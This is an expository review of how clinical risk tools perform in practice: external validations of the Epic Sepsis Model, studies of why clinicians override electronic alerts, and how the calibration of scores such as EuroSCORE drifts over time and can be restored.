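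Researchers call this *label leakage*, because the inputs partly give away the answer that the model is supposed to predict. Antibiotics are the most obvious example, but an order for a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is) can also show that a doctor is considering sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led a second Michigan study, suspects that some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) adds that such data can make a model accurate but arrive too late to help anyone start treatment sooner.

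*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covered 77,582 hospitalizations. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, using the highest score from each stay and discarding more of the late scores each time.

| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
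| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The orders in the last row are for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had placed at least one such order before the patient met the criteria. When only scores from before the first such order were counted, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

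Leakage probably explains only part of the drop in AUROC. Any model has less data early in a stay, and here the median number of laboratory and medication orders on record was 22 at the first order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis and 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so more than half of the Epic model's drop may come from having to predict earlier.

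The counting method may also have pushed the result below 0.5. A patient without sepsis whose doctor never placed such an order could reach a high score at any time in a stay of several days, while only the hours before the first order counted for a patient with sepsis. Even so, the early alerts were not useful, since of the patients the model flagged before a clinician showed any suspicion, 95% did not develop sepsis.

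Results from Texas were similar. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, using the Sepsis-3 definition and an alert threshold of 6. The model detected 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### The second version in four health systems

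Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* reports that Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, which was before the first Michigan study came out. Version 2, released in 2022, uses many decision trees instead of the single equation. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, and each health system can retrain it on its own patients' data.

The largest test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained the model. Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, depending on the site. Version 2 did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own figures for version 2 were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results were broadly in line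 with the company's.

To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues found the score at which each would catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score, by encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
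| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The same score meant different things in different hospitals. A nurse who moved from Emory to Michigan and still waited for a score of 37 would miss many patients she could catch by acting at 14. The retraining may add to the problem, because each health system now has, in effect, its own model behind the same 0-to-100 scale. A hospital that copies another's threshold can't know how well it will work.

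The model had its highest AUROC at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences in AUROC. The model seems better at finding infections that patients arrive with than those they catch in the hospital, and it did best where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. It did worse at the two sites that consisted only of a large specialist hospital, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. A 2023 study of version 1 at nine hospitals had also found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. If nearly everyone on a ward has a fast pulse and abnormal blood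 results, these signs do little to distinguish the patients with sepsis.

The figures leave out some of the fastest cases. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

Leakage seems to be a much smaller problem in version 2. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Another problem is that, under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if somebody orders a culture and antibiotics. The alerts were live during the study, so an alert could prompt a doctor to place the orders that made it correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded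 sepsis after the sites switched to version 2, which is somewhat reassuring. But the sites had been running version 1 alerts until then, so this comparison can't reveal an effect that both versions share.

### The same scores under three definitions

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that difficulty by running version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system, without showing any clinician the scores. They then evaluated the model on the same 198,494 encounters under three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, the definition American hospitals use to report on quality of care, and one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed to track sepsis nationally.

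| Definition | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| CDC tracking | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

(The last two columns use a cut-off that balances sensitivity and specificity.)

More than twice as many cases meet the Sepsis-3 definition as meet the quality-reporting definition. The model ranks patients best under the quality-reporting definition, but a larger share of its alerts are true under Sepsis-3, largely because more patients meet it. Someone could therefore make the model look better or worse by choosing which of these rows to report, even if every figure were accurate. This makes comparisons between studies of different sepsis models hard to trust unless the studies use the same definition.

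Dutta and colleagues report that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When they treated the scores as probabilities anyway, the expected calibration error was lowest under Sepsis-3, one of three sepsis definitions, at 0.05. Because only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis, a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have a lower error, 0.029. The PPV never rose above 50%, even at very high scores that few patients reached, and the model had a positive net benefit only at low thresholds.

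Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test for leakage. Discarding scores from after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference under any of the definitions. They conclude that the updated model lost little accuracy when they used only scores from before treatment, but under Sepsis-3 the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test. The model may still get some of its apparent accuracy from doctors' suspicions, though 0.75 is far better than the 0.47 of version 1.

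### Counting patients or counting predictions

A sepsis model produces dozens of scores during a single stay, and researchers evaluating it have to decide how to combine them into one result per patient. Most take the patient's highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters, using 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals where version 2 of the Epic model ran silently and without local retraining.

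They first counted each patient once, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for those who developed sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for the others. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. Then they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the past two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. With this hourly method, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

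Suppose a patient sets off false alerts on Monday and Tuesday, then a true one on Thursday, four hours before sepsis begins. Counting by patient records one success and leaves out the two false alerts, even though someone had to answer them. It also relies on hindsight, because nobody on Monday knows which eight hours will matter. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which gives the model less time to raise a false alert about them.

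The AUROC fell less in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, where evaluating each prediction separately with a 12-hour horizon gave 0.75 to 0.85. Local retraining may explain part of the difference, and so may the method, since Tuttle's team calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. That average leaves out any accuracy a model gains by giving higher scores in the first hours after admission, when most of the sepsis occurred.

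The right count depends on what the hospital does with an alert. If the first alert puts the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, counting by patient is reasonable, and Wong and colleagues find that staff would handle only four to eight alerts per case. If each alert interrupts a nurse who must decide whether the patient is getting worse now, the 21 to 35 alerts per case within 12 hours better reflect what the nurse will experience.

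Hospitals can reduce the interruptions by silencing further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining ones were still false. But Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They think that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silence the alerts that would have come at the right time.

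### Who checks, and what a check can't show

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of several of Epic's models, including those for deterioration and readmission. These models, too, had lower AUROCs than Epic had reported. Their AUROCs also varied widely between hospitals, which is a strong reason for each hospital to test a model on its own patients before relying on it.

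Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install tools like the Epic Sepsis Model without internal validation, citing a 2025 survey of American hospitals by Nong and colleagues. Retraining version 2 on local data doesn't replace validation, since a retrained model can still have a low positive predictive value or an unsuitable threshold. Hospitals have also been slow to give up the older model. In May 2025, Epic counted 125 organizations using version 1 and 78 using version 2. By August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had version 2, but more than 100 still ran version 1, four years after the first Michigan study.

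In an editorial that accompanied that study, researchers in San Francisco and at Kaiser Permanente argued that health systems should pay data scientists to evaluate models, as they already pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients. A university hospital can do this more easily than a small rural one, which may also have too few sepsis cases to estimate a model's performance precisely.

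Even a careful validation can't show that patients benefit. It can sometimes rule out a benefit, since an alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics did not make the doctor order them sooner. But an early and correct alert may not help either, as with the kidney alert at Yale. And version 1 might have helped some hospitals despite its poor AUROC, if the alerts made staff think of sepsis more often.

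Epic makes this kind of argument in Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. The company answers the 2024 study by pointing to hospitals where the model cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and got antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner. According to Dutta and colleagues, the 44% comes from a before-and-after study that identified sepsis from billing codes, and no other study suggests that the model improves outcomes. They warn that staff may also have detected more mild cases during the project, which would by itself lower the recorded death rate.

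## What alert records show about ignored warnings

To learn whether clinicians act on alerts, researchers have studied millions of log entries in which hospital software recorded an alert and the clinician's response. Most of these alerts are warnings about drug allergies or interactions, or reminders about routine care such as vaccinations. Fixed rules trigger most of them, and they rarely state a probability, so the logs are better evidence about warnings in general than about risk scores.

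Clinicians override most alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review that put the share overridden at 49% to 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found a range of 46% to 96% across 23 studies. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at a university hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that the software in two Saudi hospitals sent 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and that clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts.

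Override rates can also rise over time. Topaz, Seger and colleagues report in *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records* that clinicians at two Boston hospitals overrode 83.3% of common drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Clinicians may have been getting tired of the alerts, but the mix of alerts may also have changed. Opioid painkillers set off about a third of allergy alerts at one of the hospitals in the late 1990s, 39% there in 2002, and 48% at the two hospitals over the study's decade. Clinicians overrode 88.7% of opioid alerts but only 74.3% of penicillin alerts, so a growing opioid share would have raised the overall rate even if clinicians had responded to each kind of alert as before.

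### Overload or desensitization

Ancker and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "alert fatigue". In *cognitive overload*, clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, so useful alerts get lost among useless ones. In *desensitization*, a clinician responds less and less to an alert because they have seen it many times. A hospital can reduce overload by sending fewer uninformative alerts, but for desensitization it would do better to retire old alerts or change how they look.

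To test both ideas, Ancker and colleagues analyzed the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received 1,266,325 care reminders and 326,203 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. The table shows how acceptance of reminders varied between clinicians, after adjustment for the other factors. A ratio below 1 means lower acceptance.

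| Difference between clinicians | Ratio of acceptance rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.82) |
| Repeats make up 5 points more of all reminders | 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95) |
| 100 more visits per year | 1.01 (1.00 to 1.02) |
| One more drug alert per visit | 1.91 (1.39 to 2.64) |

If one clinician accepts 20% of reminders, a similar colleague who gets one more per visit would be expected to accept about 14%. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already received the same reminder about the same patient within a year. The number of visits made no clear difference, so a heavy workload alone does not seem to make clinicians ignore reminders.

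These results fit the overload hypothesis, except for the last row. Clinicians who got more drug alerts accepted more reminders, though overload should have made them accept fewer. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured factor, such as having many patients who take several drugs. That is plausible, but unmeasured factors could also have produced part of the effect in the first two rows.

Ignoring reminders may itself increase both their number and the share of repeats. If a clinician ignores a reminder about a blood test, the test remains undone and the reminder can come back at the next visit. Clinicians also tended to stick to their decisions. When they had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. The pattern was similar at the Boston hospitals, where clinicians overrode 77.4% of first-time allergy alerts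 and 89.7% of repeats. A doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take a drug has no reason to change that decision just because the same message appears again.

To test for desensitization, the researchers tracked six reminders that the health centers introduced during the study. If clinicians were becoming desensitized to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in people over 65 followed that pattern, and Ancker and colleagues think this was because patients seen late in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere. This is evidence that clinicians don't quickly become desensitized to a particular reminder, although six reminders is a small sample. They may already have been desensitized to reminders in general, since the typical clinician was getting more than 4,000 a year.

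An earlier study, *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012), did find a decline. It followed 178 physicians who received an alert when a patient might be suitable for a clinical trial. Over 36 weeks, their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35%, according to Ancker and colleagues. The share of alerts that led to a referral fell much further, from about 33% to 9%, according to *Study*, a trade press report from Health Data Management. Desensitization could explain both declines, but physicians may also have run out of suitable patients after referring some and ruling out others, which would reduce referrals more than responses.

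In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) found a later and smaller change among 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul. The override rate began to rise after a year, and was on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months of the study than in the first twelve. The number of alerts rose at about the same time, and the override rate rose more among doctors who received more alerts, so overload could explain this result as well as desensitization can.

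On balance, the evidence for overload is somewhat stronger, but a simpler explanation may account for much of it. Ancker and colleagues mention *probability matching*, the tendency to respond to a signal about as often as responding is useful. Clinicians who have found that one alert in ten is useful might respond to about one in ten, without being tired or overloaded. Ancker and colleagues also found that nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, though even they accepted only 0.9%. One possible reason is that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology and so learn more from the alerts. This would fit the trials in which risk estimates helped the least experienced doctors most.

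Override rates alone cannot show whether clinicians have alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews specified how to measure alert fatigue, and its measure was the number of alerts. They propose measuring a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses instead, which requires someone to judge whether each response was right.

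### Which overrides are mistakes

An override can be the right decision when few alerts are true, so some researchers have had pharmacists and doctors read patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues list, reviewers approved at least 83% of overrides of drug-allergy alerts in every study that gave a separate figure for them. The share ranged from none to 84% for drug-interaction alerts, and from 12% to 87.5% for warnings about kidney function.

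Two of the kidney figures come from intensive care units at the same Boston hospital. When the hospital used its own software, with kidney warnings tailored to be as specific as possible, reviewers judged 27% of the overrides appropriate. After the hospital switched to a commercial system, the share rose to 87.5%. The new system sent many unimportant warnings about potassium and magnesium, which clinicians were right to dismiss. A high share of appropriate overrides may therefore reflect worse alerts rather than better clinicians.

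A high overall rate of appropriate responses can hide frequent errors on the alerts that matter. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed 382 drug alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital and judged 353 of the doctors' responses (92.4%) to be appropriate. But only 28 of the alerts were relevant to the patient, and doctors responded wrongly to 15 of those. A doctor who ignored every alert would have scored as well overall, by being right about the 354 irrelevant ones. The researchers chose kinds of alert that doctors often override, and the reviewers' agreement about the responses was only fair, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

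Ray and colleagues suggest another way to distinguish fatigue from judgment: checking whether clinicians respond differently to different alerts. Prescribers in Alabama hardly did. They overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts when the patient had received the same drug before, and 98.8% when there was no record of it. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 98.5%. Doctors there told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect these alerts and click on a meaningless reason, such as the default. However, 90% of the alerts concerned a drug other than the one on the patient's allergy list, so most of them may have been false alarms.

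In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians were much more selective about which alerts they overrode. The alerts appeared when they prescribed certain anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient's record showed a previous drug of this kind, but only 4% when it didn't. Past use may or may not be a good reason to ignore the warning, but these clinicians evidently weren't dismissing it out of habit.

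A high override rate is also a poor guide to which clinicians make mistakes. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers who got more than 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while those who got fewer overrode 70%. Reviewers approved 29.4% of the overrides they examined, but the clinicians who overrode most often did only slightly worse than the rest.

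Masud and colleagues cite a study of the Boston intensive care units, conducted after the switch to the commercial system, in which inappropriate overrides carried six times the risk of adverse drug events that appropriate ones did. When patients received the drug despite the warning, a possible or definite adverse event followed 16.5% of inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of appropriate ones. Of the 56 events, four were definitely due to the drug. The published rates imply that about three quarters of the events followed overrides that the reviewers had judged appropriate, because those were much more common. Better decisions about alerts would therefore have prevented at most about a quarter of the events.

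### Fewer, quieter and better-sorted alerts

Hospitals often respond to high override rates by removing alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The rate can fall this way even if pharmacists accept no more alerts than before. Suppose they override 930 of 1,000 alerts and accept 70. If the hospital removes 500 alerts that they would have overridden anyway, they now override 430 of 500, or 86%, and still accept 70. Removing the alerts is still worthwhile because it spares staff 500 interruptions.

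Selective alerts do get much better responses than the 1% to 5% in Alabama and Saudi Arabia.

- Primary care clinicians accepted 40% of drug-interaction alerts in a system that screened out most unimportant ones, according to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*
- In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of blood-thinner alerts limited to cases with clear expert agreement, 34% of alerts led to a changed order.
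- Clinicians accepted 63% of the gene-based painkiller alerts, and the override rate stayed between 34% and 40% every year from 2020 to 2024.

The stable rate for the painkiller alert is further evidence that clinicians don't inevitably stop responding to a warning as it gets older. But none of these studies compared selective and unselective versions of the same alert. Clinicians may have responded because there were fewer alerts, or because the remaining ones were more often right.

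Clinicians may also fail to act on a selective alert if it asks for something outside their immediate task. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a 2023 trial that used alerts to recruit patients with heart failure. The software sent 1,191 alerts to 216 clinicians, who enrolled 23 of 145 eligible patients. On days when clinicians got one of these alerts, they also got a median of 28 unrelated ones.

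Removing alerts can also remove useful warnings. Masud and colleagues suggest that the Alabama hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because those patients had already received the drug. The 70% includes patients whose only earlier dose came before the allergy was recorded, and that dose may have caused the reaction. Suppressing only the 52% is safer because those patients received the drug again after the allergy was recorded. Suppressing the full 70% would also have removed 718 of the 1,074 alerts that prescribers accepted that year.

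Another approach is to sort alerts by severity so that the most dangerous combinations stand out. The Boston allergy alerts already named the patient's past reaction, if known, but this made little difference. Clinicians overrode 83.6% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 86.9% of the others. They paid more attention to how closely the drug matched the allergy, overriding 74.6% of alerts for an exact match and 89.1% for a drug in the same group. Making severe alerts harder to dismiss might have a larger effect, but these figures don't measure that.

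The Seoul hospital made its alerts less intrusive by showing them as a line of text under the prescription, in a color that indicated severity, and letting doctors carry on without responding. Cha and colleagues report an override rate of 61.9%, which is low by the standards of alerts that interrupt. They counted an alert as heeded if the doctor changed or deleted the order as it advised, but Park and colleagues later found that doctors at the same hospital often entered the same order again within 48 hours. Of the 382 alerts in that later study, 200 had been logged as overridden and 182 as heeded. After reading the records, the reviewers classed 355 as overridden, including at least 155 of the 182 logged as heeded.

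Logs can also make clinicians look less responsive than they are. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system that moved one reminder to a new display format, after which it appeared 4.92 times per patient instead of 1.12. Clinicians clicked on its link 0.67 times per patient in both formats, so the click rate per appearance fell from about 60% to 14%, a drop that could easily be mistaken for severe alert fatigue.

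## Long-term follow-up: how calibration is lost and restored

A ten-year-old risk score may be badly wrong because it describes how past patients fared under the treatment of their day, whereas a drug allergy rule of the same age is probably still right. The checks on the Epic Sepsis Model mostly compared hospitals within a short period, but finding out how a score's accuracy changes over time takes years of follow-up. Heart surgeons have one of the longest such records.

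The best-known risk score for heart surgery in Europe is EuroSCORE, the European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in the hospital after the operation. It came out in 1999 as a points total, and a logistic regression version followed in 2003. Surgeons use it to advise patients, and auditors use it to judge whether a hospital has more deaths than its patients' condition would explain.

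### EuroSCORE and the fall in deaths

*Cardiac surgery in older patients* (Jones, Loubani and colleagues, 2021) includes a table of yearly figures from the UK national audit of heart surgery, which also included some Irish hospitals. The table shows the average risk that the logistic EuroSCORE predicted and the share of patients who died.

| Year | Aged 70–79: predicted | Aged 70–79: died | Aged 80 or over: predicted | Aged 80 or over: died |
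|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002/03 | 7.9% | 5.1% | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 2004/05 | 8.6% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 9.7% |
| 2006/07 | 9.2% | 4.9% | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| 2008/09 | 9.7% | 4.8% | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| 2010/11 | 9.8% | 4.4% | 14.9% | 6.7% |
| 2012/13 | 10.4% | 4.1% | 15.4% | 5.7% |
| 2014/15 | 10.7% | 3.5% | 16.0% | 4.8% |
| 2015/16 | 10.6% | 3.0% | 15.0% | 4.4% |

In England and Wales, hospital deaths after heart surgery fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011, while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. For patients in their seventies, the score predicted about one and a half times as many deaths as occurred in the first year. In the last year, it predicted three and a half times as many as occurred. The score still ranked patients well, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so monitoring only the AUROC would not have revealed the problem.

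Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) reported in a conference presentation, *Dynamic clinical prediction models for cardiac surgery*, that predicted deaths were 2.7 times observed deaths by April 2010. A hospital with typical patients and twice the national death rate would then still have had fewer deaths than the score predicted. Jones and colleagues explain that the national audit kept recalibrating the score to prevent this. But a surgeon who put a patient's details into the original formula would still have got an inflated risk, and might have talked the patient out of a worthwhile operation.

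EuroSCORE II, built on data from 22,381 patients in 43 countries, replaced the original in 2012. van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, tested it on 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. It ranked patients well but overestimated deaths in every quarter, with a ratio of observed to expected deaths between 0.50 and 0.95. The score was too high from the start and its performance did not change much over the seven years, so this doesn't look like drift. Dutch hospitals may have had better results than the average hospital that supplied the data. According to EuroSCORE's website, the model needs recalibrating again, and a third version is in development.

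### Regression and machine learning

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern outside heart surgery, which could be a special case because its results improved so much. They built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to predict which patients would develop a kidney injury in the hospital, and checked each model over the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients but overstated the risk. The overstatement grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. The growth was closely linked to changes in how often patients developed kidney injuries.

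Machine learning does not reliably protect a score from aging. Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also compared models that predict death within 30 days of admission, and a form of logistic regression that limits the size of its weights drifted about as little as the random forest. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmissions with the opposite result from the kidney study. When researchers tested the models on later patients, logistic regression had a calibration slope of about 1, while the tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93, which means their predictions were somewhat too extreme.

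One plausible reason for the mixed results is that simple and flexible models go wrong in different ways. A simple equation may overestimate risk for some patients and underestimate it for others, yet still be right on average for the mix of patients it was developed on. When that mix changes, the errors stop canceling out. A flexible model makes fewer such errors, but it can pick up chance patterns in the old data that don't recur.

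### An abrupt shift

EuroSCORE lost calibration over years, but during Covid-19 this happened within weeks. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) studied a score that estimates whether a patient admitted with Covid-19 will be alive after 28 days. They built it from 7,346 patients admitted to Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, between early March and late April 2020, then applied it to 25,677 patients admitted over the next two years. About 23% of patients died in the first period and 11% in the second, as treatments, vaccines and variants of the virus changed.

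The score's AUROC barely changed, from 0.772 at a hospital left out of the development data to 0.758 in the later patients. But its average calibration error (the typical gap between the stated risk and the observed frequency) rose from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points. Old and very ill patients were still the most likely to die, but everyone's risk had fallen. Over a wide range of decision thresholds, the outdated score had a negative net benefit, so doctors would have made better decisions without it. Levy and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a tree-based method, and both drifted almost as far. Choosing a different method can't help if deaths halve for reasons that none of the inputs record.

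### Four causes of drift

A change in the patients is the most obvious cause, but it does not always matter. If a score gives the right risk for both urgent and planned operations, a rise in urgent operations raises predicted and observed deaths together. In the Netherlands, the share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54% without much effect on EuroSCORE II's performance. A score loses calibration when patients change in a way it does not measure. Jones and colleagues think that patients of a given age may have become fitter. Surgeons can also now send some patients for valve replacement through a blood vessel instead of open surgery, and a list of diagnoses may miss how this changes the group that still has open surgery.

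Better treatment worsens a score's calibration more directly, because a patient with the same measurements now has a lower risk. This was probably the main reason EuroSCORE lost calibration and one of the main reasons Covid-19 scores did.

A change in measurement can make a prediction inaccurate even if patients and treatment stay the same. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (Reynard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for T-MACS, a score that emergency departments in Manchester use for patients with chest pain. It adds 0.089 to the log odds for each unit of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Suppose a hospital switched to a blood test that read 10 units higher on the same sample. Every patient's predicted odds would rise by a factor of 2.4, and a predicted risk of 1.5% would become 3.6%. T-MACS classes patients below 2%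 as very low risk, which allows doctors to send them home, so doctors using the new test would keep some patients in the hospital unnecessarily. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) cites research that found this kind of miscalibration in nine real examples.

Changes in how risk factors are recorded may also have contributed to EuroSCORE's drift. British heart surgery's risk-adjusted death rates have been public since 2005, which gives surgeons a reason to record every risk factor a patient has. More thorough recording would raise the number of predicted deaths even if the patients stayed the same. Nobody has shown how much of the rise this explains, but *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI systems after installation, suggests that recording deserves more attention than it gets. In that study, missing inputs,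 delayed data and similar signs of a change in workflow tracked the loss of calibration more closely than changes in the patients did. Calibration also got worse well before the AUROC did.

The remaining cause is the use of the score itself. Reynard and colleagues expect T-MACS to lose accuracy partly because the decisions doctors make with it change what happens to patients. EuroSCORE may have lost accuracy in a similar way across a whole country. Jones and colleagues associate the improvement in care with the national database, which used the score to compare hospitals. If they are right, EuroSCORE helped cause the fall in deaths that made it inaccurate.

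### Predictions that defeat or confirm themselves

An early warning system might estimate a 40% risk of getting worse for each of 100 ward patients, and under ordinary care 40 of them would get worse. But the warning brings a nurse to the bedside, and early treatment prevents half of these cases, so only 20 patients get worse. An auditor who compares predictions with outcomes will find a predicted risk of 40% and an observed rate of 20%. The system's positive predictive value will have halved too, so it will look worse on both measures because its warnings led to effective treatment.

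A grim forecast can have the opposite effect. Suppose an outdated score gives each of 100 patients with severe brain injuries a 90% risk of death, when only 70 would die with full treatment. Because of the forecast, doctors and families withdraw life support from 70 patients, all of whom die. Of the 30 who get full treatment, 21 die. The total is 91 deaths, one more than the score predicted. An auditor would call the score well calibrated, although 21 of the patients who lost life support would have lived with full treatment.

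Outcomes recorded after a hospital starts using a score don't show on their own whether the score is accurate. Good calibration might mean that the score is accurate and nobody acts on it, or that it is wrong and people act on it too much. If a score was perfectly calibrated before anyone used it, and remains so afterwards in the same kinds of patients, its use has not reduced the number of events at any level of risk. This would be a disappointing result for an early warning system, but it would count as a success in a normal audit.

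Levy and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They excluded some patients with do-not-resuscitate orders because such orders can bias the outcome. Northwell's triage and palliative care teams had also used the survival score extensively, so it may have influenced whether some patients in the later data survived.

Retraining a score on data of this kind can make the score worse. Suppose the hospital in the first example updates its system with the new outcomes. The system now gives the 100 patients a risk of 20%. If staff respond only above 30%, they stop responding to these patients, and 40 get worse instead of 20. The next update will put the risk back up to 40%, the staff will start responding again, and the cycle can repeat.

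The ranking can suffer as well. Suppose a second group of 100 patients has a true risk of 25%, and staff don't treat them because they are under the threshold. In this group 25 get worse, compared with 20 in the first. A score refitted to these outcomes will rank the first group as safer, although it is sicker, because the refitting doesn't account for the effect of treatment. Frequent retraining, the obvious remedy for drift, therefore calls for caution. Jenkins and colleagues cite Lenert and others, who argued in 2019 that models alter the data people use to judge them and can become hazardous if nobody monitors them.

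### Repairing a score

Recalibration is fairly simple when the score itself has little influence on outcomes. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* (Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues, 2018) reviews the methods, which range from resetting one number to rebuilding the model.

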